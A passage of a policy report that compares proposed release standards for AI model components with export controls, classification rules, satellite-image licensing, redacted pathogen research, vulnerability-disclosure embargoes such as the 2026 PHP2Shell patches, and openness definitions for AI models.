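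The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after many objections. American negotiators failed to narrow the international list in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The list had broadly covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and members limited this to software for commanding and controlling intrusion software. They also exempted technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure (reporting and fixing flaws) or cyber incident response (dealing with attacks). A member of the US negotiating group wrote in The Hill that the changes were meant to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences.

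BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) describes the American version that eventually followed. It combines limits on components with conditions on recipients and purposes:

| What someone wants to send | Treatment under the US rule |
|---|---|
| A published tool or exploit | Outside the rule |
| An unpublished exploit | Not on the list of controlled cybersecurity items |
| Knowledge of how to develop intrusion software | Controlled, except for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
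| A tool that commands intrusion software, for a foreign bank or hospital | Usually no licence needed |
| The same tool, for a government that the US considers a concern | Usually a licence needed |

The exemption for banks and hospitals does not apply if the sender has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. Military hacking tools can also fall under stricter rules.

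The record on surveillance is much less encouraging. The EU had intrusion software on its control list from 2015, but Hinck reports that revelations continued about European companies selling surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators. Licensing does little when the government issuing the licences is willing to approve the sale or does not look closely. A release standard that only the developer enforces has a similar problem.

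The biggest difficulty in applying this approach to AI is the test of whether a tool is "specially designed" for intrusion. GLM 5.3 turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks, but it is a general-purpose model that people also use to write ordinary software. Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to a purpose its developer never intended. A standard for weights should therefore be based on what a model can do, including after hostile fine-tuning, instead of what its developer designed it for.

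Tests of purpose make more sense for data. A developer might have a good reason to keep a set of hacking challenges or dangerous biology questions off the internet but share it with another company that needs to test its own model. A standard without an exemption for such sharing would repeat the mistake of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on intrusion software.

### Missile parts and complete missiles

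The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of 35 countries, has sorted missile technology into two categories since 1987. Category I contains the items the group considers most sensitive. These include complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and major parts such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems that meet certain thresholds. Members should normally refuse to export Category I items, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. Category II covers less sensitive items, including propellants, materials, test equipment and some smaller complete systems, and members decide on these case by case.

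The regime's technical annex has a rule for combinations that AI standards could borrow. A system that includes a Category I item becomes Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item. Suppose a company puts restricted weights inside a phone app with a strong safety filter. If a user can extract the weights from the phone, the app should have the same restrictions as the weights. If the weights instead stay on the company's servers and the app only sends questions to them, the rule does not apply, because the user never receives the weights.

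Under the US rule on hacking tools, combining a controlled function with an uncontrolled one can remove the control. According to the BIS guidance, a program that both breaks into computers and commands other intrusion software counts as intrusion software, which is not on the controlled list. An AI standard with such a rule would let a developer publish restricted weights by bundling them with something harmless.

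The missile rule also has a gap. It is triggered by a single sensitive item, so it would not by itself cover a dangerous combination of less sensitive ones. Members try to close this gap by considering how the buyer might use an export, and by requiring licences even for unlisted items if they learn that the buyer wants them for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Both measures depend on having a particular buyer to investigate, and there is none when someone publishes a dataset.

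Members also have to consider how far a user could modify a rocket to trade range for payload, since one that carries 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres may be able to carry 500 kilograms for 300. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss similarly tested what users could make the model do by modifying it. Engineers can calculate a rocket's trade-off fairly well from physics, but nobody can yet calculate what a model will be able to do after fine-tuning.

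The Missile Technology Control Regime has slowed the spread of missiles without stopping it. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure, but North Korea and Iran, which are not members, built long-range missiles anyway. The controls have also hindered space programmes, because satellite launchers use much of the same technology as missiles. In 1992, the United States imposed sanctions over a Russian plan to sell India rocket engines and the knowledge to make them. Russia then agreed to supply finished engines without the know-how. India did not successfully fly its own engine of this type until 2014, partly because of the sanctions.

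Separating finished engines from production knowledge made sense because each engine can launch only one rocket. The regime treats factories for Category I items even more strictly than the items themselves, and members agree not to export those factories at all. Model weights are also a finished product, but anyone who has them can make unlimited copies without the means to train the model. A standard that followed the missile example and guarded training code more closely than weights would therefore put the stricter control on the wrong component if the concern is misuse of the existing model.

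Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI models. Satellites can detect test launches and large factories, while a leaked weights file fits on a few disks. Missile technology also changes more slowly, so a fixed threshold for AI would need revising much sooner than the missile thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. Those have lasted for decades, partly because they are tied to the weight of an early nuclear warhead. But in 2020 the United States decided to treat some large but slow drones as Category II, because rules written for missiles were holding back its drone exports.

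### Facts that are secret only in combination

US Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, addresses the gap in the missile rule through its rule on classification by compilation. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the separate facts do not, and that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. For example, a list of fuel deliveries and a list of building repairs might each be harmless, but together they could show where a secret unit works.

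A similar test for AI components would ask whether two of them together save an attacker more than the sum of what each saves alone. In the notation used earlier, the extra saving from releasing both x and y is

c(k, S ∪ {x}) + c(k, S ∪ {y}) − c(k, S) − c(k, S ∪ {x, y}).

In the earlier invented example, the dataset and the model each cut a $10 million cost to $9 million, but together they cut it to $0.5 million. The extra saving is 9 + 9 − 10 − 0.5 = $7.5 million. A positive result means the components are complements, so a developer should decide on them together. A negative result means they are substitutes, like Olmo's weights and the data and code for reproducing them.

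A developer could estimate this for the main combinations of its own components, but not easily for combinations of other developers' components. The executive order has a similar limit. It covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify a collection that a private citizen assembles from public sources.

In 1979, the US government used a law on nuclear secrets to try to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge temporarily barred publication, but the government abandoned the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information from someone else. If the pieces are public, stopping one person from assembling them only helps until another person does the same, and AI agents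 make them easier to assemble.

Compilation rules can also hide far more than necessary, since almost any two facts reveal something when combined. Under the order, officials therefore may not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to, nor basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The worked release decision in the previous section had the opposite default. A disclosed secret, like released weights, cannot be taken back, but the order allows some risk for the sake of public access. A release standard might reasonably do the same for data and documentation, and keep the cautious default for components whose release could do serious harm.

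### Satellite images and comparable sources

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private American satellites that photograph the Earth. In 2020, it adopted tiers that depend on whether customers can already get comparable raw images elsewhere. They are the closest government equivalent to the reference-model tests that AI developers use:

| Tier | Where comparable images are already available | Main conditions | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
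|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From sources without a US licence, such as foreign companies | Basic legal requirements | People can already download a similar model |
| 2 | Only from other US-licensed satellites | The government can also order temporary limits on imaging | Similar models exist, but only as hosted services |
| 3 | Nowhere | As in tier 2, with possible temporary restrictions for the particular satellite | No similar model is available |

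The distinction between tiers 1 and 2 depends on whether anyone can still cut off the supply. During a war, the US government could order all the satellites it licenses to stop photographing a region, but this would achieve little if a foreign company sold the same images. DeepSeek's reference tiers similarly distinguish downloadable models from hosted ones, though DeepSeek cannot control its competitors' services.

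NOAA considers images comparable if customers could substitute one for another. It weighs factors such as the level of detail, the wavelengths a satellite records and how often it can photograph the same place. Applied to AI models, this test would be broader than ranking them by a score, because it would also count differences such as the cost of running them.

The special restrictions in tier 3 also expire, normally within three years, after which the satellite's operator can sell images that nobody else offers. In August 2023, NOAA lifted 39 such restrictions. A time limit protects companies when officials fail to review a rule. It is less risky for images than for weights, because the government can still order a satellite to stop taking pictures of a place if circumstances change.

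NOAA's task is easier in other ways too. Customers receive images, not the satellite itself, so they cannot copy it or modify it to see more. Officials can compare image catalogues and technical specifications, whereas a comparison of AI models can change with the choice of test. A rival satellite also usually takes years to build.

Even so, keeping the comparison up to date has been difficult. A 1996 US law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that were more detailed than those already on the market. For years the limit was two metres per pixel. Half-metre images from French satellites went on sale in about 2012, but NOAA did not relax the American limit to 0.4 metres until 2020. The new limit allowed 25 times as many pixels for the same area. Until then, archaeologists and human-rights researchers who relied on American images had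 a much poorer view of Israel and the Palestinian territories than of most other places. If a similar rule for AI lagged by eight years, a developer today would be comparing its new model with models older than GPT-2.

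## Precedents in publishing dangerous research and software flaws

Scientists and security researchers usually decide for themselves what to withhold from publication, whereas government officials decide what may be exported. Biologists have announced findings without the methods or gene sequence, and people who discover software flaws often wait months before explaining how to exploit them. Like AI developers, they know they cannot take back what they publish.

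### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

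US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December 2011, its members unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. They thought benefits such as better vaccines did not justify the risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Authorised researchers would still have received the full details. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

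Some of what the board wanted to protect was already public. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, so other laboratories knew that the virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The board later described the techniques as well known. The list of mutations was probably the most useful secret left, and it is short enough to fit in an email.

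In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries, who called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again in March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

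| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both airborne and highly pathogenic | Yes, because the altered virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the original |
| Would the data help public health? | Yes, in monitoring wild strains and preparing vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon, because wild strains may evolve differently |
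| Would secrecy do harm? | Yes, it could damage international cooperation on flu | Cooperation mattered, but not enough to justify publication |

The most important disagreement was over how dangerous the altered virus was, a question that experiments could settle. The board also advised against adding anything that would let readers make a virus with both properties. In the terms used for AI components, the board was trying to keep the published paper from completing a sufficient set.

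The board also changed its advice for a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns, quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Both the majority and the minority wanted the US government to build such a system. Because redaction had turned out to be impractical, the reversal is weak evidence that full publication was safe.

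The Dutch government then used export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper to *Science*, treating sending the manuscript abroad as an export that needed a permit, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier applied for the permit under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

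Erasmus Medical Center challenged the permit requirement, but in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover Fouchier's work. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because the centre already had its permit and so no longer had a sufficient interest in the outcome. As in Bernstein's case over encryption, the courts made no final ruling on whether the government could require permission to publish.

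### A toxin published without its gene sequence

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health described a botulinum toxin they had found in a baby with botulism. Doctors treat the disease with antitoxins, antibodies that each neutralise a particular type of toxin. Arnon's team reported that none of the antitoxins against the seven known types worked well against this one, and called it type H. The team's papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left out the gene sequence, which a skilled person could have used to make a toxin with no treatment. They planned to publish it once an effective antitoxin existed.

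In December 2014, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the botulinum strain, including the toxin gene, and described the toxin as a mosaic of types F and A. In 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it.

Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the team believed in 2013. The approach was also better designed than the H5N1 redaction, because the team left out one well-defined component, published the rest, and named the event that would end the secrecy. But outsiders could not see the part of the gene that resembled type A, which made it harder for them to check whether the secrecy was justified. A release standard could avoid this problem by requiring that a withheld component go to an independent laboratory, with a deadline for testing whether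 the reason for withholding it is correct.

### Reviewing research before it starts

In its 2012 report, the NSABB argued that scientists and their funders should identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. The US government adopted a policy based on this principle the same week. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a broader replacement, due to take effect a year later. It covered federally funded research in two categories:

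| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic, or that the work might turn into one |
| Research covered | Work likely to have one of nine effects, such as making an agent more virulent or harder to treat, and to produce results that others could directly misuse | Work likely to make such a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between people |
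| Who reviews it | The lead researcher, a committee at the institution, then the funding agency | The same, plus a panel from the agency's parent department |
| When | Before the work begins, and again if results change the risk | Before the agency funds the work, and again if results change the risk |

The H5N1 experiments would probably have been in Category 2. Reviewers would have seen a proposal to make the virus airborne in mammals, and could have agreed on a publication plan before there were any results to redact. The policy would have been less useful for the botulinum toxin, because Arnon's team was investigating a baby's illness and had no reason to expect a new type. Early review can only cover results that somebody foresees, so the policy also required researchers to report unexpected ones.

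On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. The term roughly means work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

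The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and they missed that deadline in September 2025. As of late 2026, an American laboratory's obligations depend on its funding agency's current terms, so the 2024 policy is more useful as an example of how to organise a review than as a guide to those obligations.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which the Wassenaar members exempted from their controls in 2017, routinely withholds information for a limited time. The finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and sets a deadline. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch, and publishes it with an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The finder may later publish working exploit code, which lets people test whether the patch protects them but also saves attackers some work.

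The deadline keeps a slow maker from leaving its customers exposed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set out these terms in the July 2025 version of its policy:

| Situation | What Project Zero does |
|---|---|
| The maker publishes a patch within 90 days | Waits 30 days after the patch, then publishes the details |
| No patch after 90 days | Publishes the details, or allows 14 more days if a patch is almost ready |
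| Attackers are already using the flaw | Gives the maker 7 days instead of 90 |
| Any new report | Names the product and the deadline within about a week, but not the flaw |

Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox began from public fixes of this kind. In 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into internet addresses, software makers designed their patches to make the flaw hard to work out. Moussouris, who helped Kaminsky coordinate the disclosure, writes in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that a security company still published the details by accident 13 days later.

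### The PHP patches of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers patched two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could cause PHP to leave incomplete internal data behind, later treat it as valid and corrupt its own memory. An attacker could use this to run code on a server without logging in.

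The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the memory problem to 2024. A developer noticed it then, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and each possible fix had serious drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and could not choose between them, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure". AI-assisted researchers then found a working attack within two weeks of starting to look:

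| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif starts an audit under an OpenAI programme for open-source software |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the memory flaw, and Calif shows that attackers can exploit it |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software supplier, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
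| 17 October | The first known attempts at exploitation |
| 20 October | A forum user posts the flaws' identification numbers, and the PHP team brings the release forward by a day |
| 21 October | Chainguard publishes fixed software at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the official patches |

The 71 days between the first report and the patches were well within the usual 90. But many more people knew the secret than in an ordinary disclosure. A PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) said close to 100 companies were preparing fixes. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%. The forum user later said they had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also posted a video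 of its attack by mistake, about half an hour after the PHP team announced the new date.

Embargoes can also fail without a leak, if somebody else finds the same flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his company used its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt asking for serious flaws in PHP. Its only advance information was which software to examine. This makes Project Zero's early announcements riskier than they were in 2025, because they also name the product.

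Suppose, using invented figures, that outsiders independently find a given flaw once every 200 days on average. The chance that someone finds it during a 71-day embargo is 1 − e^(−71/200), or about 30%. If AI tools cut the average to 20 days, the chance rises to 97%, and the embargo would have to be shortened to about a week to bring it back to 30%. A week would have been very short for PHP, whose fix affected memory management in nearly every request. The foundation uses AI to check and sort reports, but people still work on every patch. Since July they had also dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports.

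Lorenc said he released the fix early because the flaw was so easy to find, news of it was spreading, and other companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, replied that people had only been probing servers and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes sided with the foundation, arguing that someone is always probing and that an embargo that ends whenever this happens would be worthless. Barnes seems right about the early release, but it still matters that the flaw was so easy to find, because the embargo was protecting less than its members assumed.

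*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if details of the flaws leaked or attackers began exploiting them.

But the companies involved disagreed about what counted as exploitation and who could end the embargo. A standard for staged AI releases needs to settle both questions in advance, since developers will face similar pressure when a component leaks.

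Browsers update themselves, but PHP fixes usually reach a server through its operating system or hosting company, so publishing the patches did not install them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. According to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

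The feared mass attacks did not come at first. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credited both the embargo and luck. The embargo had largely held and let the biggest hosting companies prepare, and the flaws happened to be hard to exploit. Others wondered whether the industry had overreacted, and Irei (2026) took up that question in December in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The lack of mass attacks can't settle it, since either good preparation or an exaggerated threat would explain it.

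The repairs also took more than one attempt. Another PHP flaw was disclosed two days after the October patches and was not fixed until 19 November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the release that day corrected seven critical flaws, including one that the October patches had only partly fixed.

### Applying the lessons to open weights

The H5N1 dispute suggests that review works better before researchers submit a paper than after, when they have announced the result and journals are waiting. The argument for early review is even stronger for weights, because a developer can't reliably remove one ability from a finished model the way an editor can cut a paragraph from a paper. Before training, the developer can still filter the data, choose the reinforcement-learning tasks, and decide which results would stop it from publishing the weights.

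Early review is also harder for AI. Fouchier set out to make a virus airborne, while Moonshot noticed its models' growing hacking skills as it scaled up training. A review of the plan before training therefore needs to be followed by a review of the finished model. The US policy on pathogens also relied on public funding, and governments have little such influence over companies that train models with their own money.

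Institutions for restricted sharing need to exist before anyone has something to share. In 2012, the NSABB had a plausible plan for redaction but nobody to decide who should receive the details. The PHP team had a network of distributors and hosting companies, and the secret held for about ten weeks. Proposals for managed access to biological AI tools would also set up the checks in advance.

The PHP embargo had to last only until the patches were ready, though, and a leak a day or two early did limited damage. A dangerous model's weights might need protection for years, which requires a secure environment instead of distributed copies.

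Delaying publication helps most when someone can use the time to deploy a defence. PHP's developers used their 71 days to write patches and get them to large hosting companies. Arnon's team was waiting for an antitoxin. The H5N1 papers appeared about six months after the board's first advice, long enough to clarify the findings but not to build better flu surveillance.

A developer can't patch every copy of an open-weight model, so the defence has to protect the people the model could harm. Delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking can therefore help if software makers use the model to find and fix flaws first. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that OpenAI's programme gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that were not available to everyone. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months,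 which could provide time for such work. That is longer than the PHP embargo, but many servers were still unpatched when Whittaker wrote, nine days after the fixes came out. Before publishing the weights, a developer should therefore measure how many likely targets have installed the fixes. For biological threats, where a new vaccine or treatment can take years, a delay of a few months would achieve much less.

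## Who writes the standards and how they are negotiated

The companies that shared the PHP secret fell out partly because nobody had settled who could end the embargo. AI developers agree even less on who decides which components they may publish. In 2023, Seger and colleagues found no obvious candidate to write a release standard. Several organisations have since published definitions, rankings or guidance, which differ in which components they cover, who makes the decisions, and whether they consider a model's dangers.

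| Document | Components covered | Who decides | Does risk affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition, 2024 | Weights, code, training data or information about it | The board of the Open Source Initiative, after volunteers voted on components | No |
| Model Openness Framework, 2024 | 16, from weights to research papers | The authors set the classes, and developers classify their own models | No |
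| Partnership on AI's guidance, 2023–24 | Mostly weights, with a suggestion to release other parts separately | Partnership on AI, after consulting experts | Yes, but without thresholds |
| DeepSeek's policy, 2026 | Weights | DeepSeek | Yes, through three tiers |

The definition and the openness framework cover many components but leave out risk. Partnership on AI and DeepSeek consider risk, though they deal mostly with weights. The 2023 proposal called for a single standard that covers many components and also addresses risk.

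### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, which requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. In 2022, the OSI began work on an equivalent definition for AI. Its partners objected to a plan to finish in 2025 because they feared that the term "open-source AI" would lose its meaning or that EU regulators would define it first. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024.

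Early that year, four working groups with 32 members in total each studied one system: Meta's Llama 2, the international language model BLOOM, the research model Pythia, and OpenCV, a software library for computer vision. They took a list of components from a draft of the Model Openness Framework and voted on whether people needed each one to use, study, modify or share the system. *Report on working group recommendations*, posted on the OSI's forum, gives the results. The organisers had compared each component's votes with µ, the average for all components, using thresholds that the Open Source Initiative later described:

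| Votes | Rating | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2µ | Required | Weights, architecture, inference code, training code, supporting software |
| 1.5µ to 2µ | Likely required | Data-processing code |
| µ to 1.5µ | Maybe required | Training data, testing data, research paper |
| 0.5µ to µ | Likely not required | Model card, evaluation code |
| Less than 0.5µ | Not required | Data card, evaluation results, technical report |

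The organisers set the cutoff below "likely required", so the draft definition did not require training data. They cited a large drop in votes at that point, though the Open Source Initiative called the cutoff arbitrary in its own account of the process.

A threshold based on the average can exclude components that every member supports. If all 32 members had voted for every component, each would have received exactly µ votes and none would have counted as required. A fixed threshold, such as two-thirds of the members, would avoid this. The members also rated components one at a time, so their votes could not reflect how components combine. That may be tolerable in a definition of openness, but a safety standard written this way would miss dangerous combinations.

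The count also contained a mistake. Only members of the Llama 2 group could vote against a component, and nobody noticed this until September 2024. The OSI recounted without the negative votes and got the same result.

Some voters also had a stake in the outcome. Three of the six members of the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which made Pythia, and two of the eight in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. The organisers wanted people who knew the systems well. They said the votes were very similar in all four groups, which makes it unlikely that developers' employees decided the result.

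Volunteers then tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. BLOOM and two others needed only a change of licence, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked required components. The OSI had wanted to know whether a rule without mandatory training data would include Pythia and exclude Llama 2. Adjusting a definition until it fits familiar examples is a reasonable way to define a word but a bad way to write a safety standard, because nobody should decide which models are safe before seeing the tests.

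### What the definition requires and why people dispute it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, developers must publish the weights on terms that the OSI accepts, along with the code for preparing the data and training the model. The data requirements depend on the data's legal status. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers must share data that anyone may copy and redistribute. If the data is on public websites or for sale, they must say where to get it. If they cannot share it, as with medical records, they must describe it well enough for a hospital to build a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

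Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, objected that this does not let the public reproduce a model. FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unconvinced a year later. Others thought nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI at all.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that a rule demanding open data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) notes that EU copyright law lets developers train on some material that they may not redistribute. The OSI also argues that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily work from its training data. That is right about fine-tuning but less convincing about studying a model, since an auditor tracing the source of a bias often needs the original data. But one participant in the OSI's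 forum pointed out that even Pythia would fail a strict open-data rule, because its public dataset contains material without an open licence.

Neither side of this dispute addresses danger, and the OSI treats responsible development and government regulation as a separate discussion. Suppose a company publishes a biological model but withholds measurements of dangerous viruses that it could legally share. The company might lose the "open source" label for this precaution, because the OSI's examples of good reasons for withholding data are privacy, copyright and the protection of Indigenous knowledge. The OSI does allow developers to withhold data for "explainable reasons", and it could fix the problem by stating that a serious hazard is one of them.

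The OSI planned to consider changes every quarter. A conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was due to include news of recommendations to the board for an updated version. But version 1.0 was still current in November 2026, when the OSI began a series of public discussions about the definition's future, announced in Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

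### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects, offers a ranking instead of a single pass mark. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, divided releases into three classes, of which Class I is the most complete. Their requirements only partly match the OSI's:

| Component | Class III, "Open Model" | Class II, "Open Tooling" | Class I, "Open Science" | OSI definition |
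|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model card and data card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training and inference code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-processing code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Yes, under any licence or none | Whatever the developer can legally share |
| Research paper | No | No | Yes | No |

A release that meets only the minimum requirements for Class II would fail the OSI's definition, because Class II doesn't require the data-processing code. Every required component except the training data needs an open licence. If the weights have a restrictive licence, the model gets no class, however much else the developer has published.

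This is strict enough that Kimi K3.1 Pro would be unclassified, because its weights have a custom licence, which White and colleagues do not accept. Ai2's much more complete Olmicro release would probably be in Class I if its licences and documents meet the detailed requirements.

The class doesn't measure how dangerous either model is. If Moonshot switched to an accepted licence and added any missing documents, its model would enter Class III with the same hacking capabilities. A higher class can carry more risk, because Class I requires the release of intermediate checkpoints, some of which may predate the model's safety training.

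White and colleagues say their classes measure completeness, but they also say the framework can help people find models they can "safely" adopt. That claim could mislead a buyer who sees a Class I badge. Printing a separate hazard rating beside the badge would be safer, because a single combined score could let good documentation make up for dangerous capabilities.

Developers assign their own models a class with the help of an online tool, and anyone who disagrees can file a dispute. The system relies on developers being honest and on false claims damaging their reputations. This is reasonable for openness, because outsiders can easily see when a promised file is missing. It would work less well for safety, because checking a claim about a model's knowledge of bioweapons takes expertise, computing power and sometimes secret test questions.

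The framework recommends different kinds of licences for code, data and documents, which can be confusing. On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW 1.1, a single permissive licence that can cover all of them. Nvidia plans to use it for future versions of four model families, including Nemotron. A single licence simplifies a complete release, but a developer that wants stricter terms for one component has to leave it out of the bundle.

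### Guidance that considers risk

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Experts from industry, academia and civil society discussed how to reduce the risks of open models and who should be responsible for each measure. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 measures. Ten, such as filtering training data, are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

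Partnership on AI had already advised developers of the most advanced models to begin with restricted access. After the workshop, it also suggested publishing other components in place of the weights. For example, researchers could look for biases using only a model's architecture and training data. This resembles the 2023 proposal, but Partnership on AI did not say which combinations would be safe. Withholding only the weights is not always enough, because someone with Olmo's data and code could rebuild the model for about $3 million. Partnership on AI also acknowledged that nobody had yet specified the level of risk at which a developer should not publish.

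The workshop's most useful idea for a future standard was Partnership on AI's suggestion that platforms hosting models could check certain models' documents and safety tests before accepting an upload. Partnership on AI warned that these checks would be awkward for projects that publish frequent updates and might turn a neutral platform into something like a publisher.

Mozilla and Columbia University ran the Columbia Convening, which first met in New York in February 2024 to discuss what openness should mean for AI. A second meeting, in San Francisco that November, focused on safety. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after six weeks of preparation in working groups. They concluded that openness can make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny, and drew up a research agenda and a survey of safety tools. The agenda and survey are more useful to a developer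 that has already decided to publish than to one still deciding whether it should.

Work on formal standards has moved towards testing. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that assessors can check. The new foundation plans to produce test criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of components, but the announcement includes no conditions for publishing the components. Barrett and colleagues' advice on staged release is the closest equivalent in the tradition of NIST, the US standards agency, though it comes from a university.

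Appia would let a company that builds on a model reuse the developer's evidence that the model meets a requirement, instead of repeating the test. This would save a lot of work with hosted models. With open weights, the evidence may no longer apply after someone has fine-tuned the model, so a standard would need to specify which changes require a new test. Appia's 13 named founding members are all companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and none is Chinese, although Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models.

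### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models caused a public argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported 25 initial signatories, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI had joined by then, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline.

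The letter argues that open weights give more people access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If only a few companies held such models, a breach or failure at one could affect everyone. The signatories want the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

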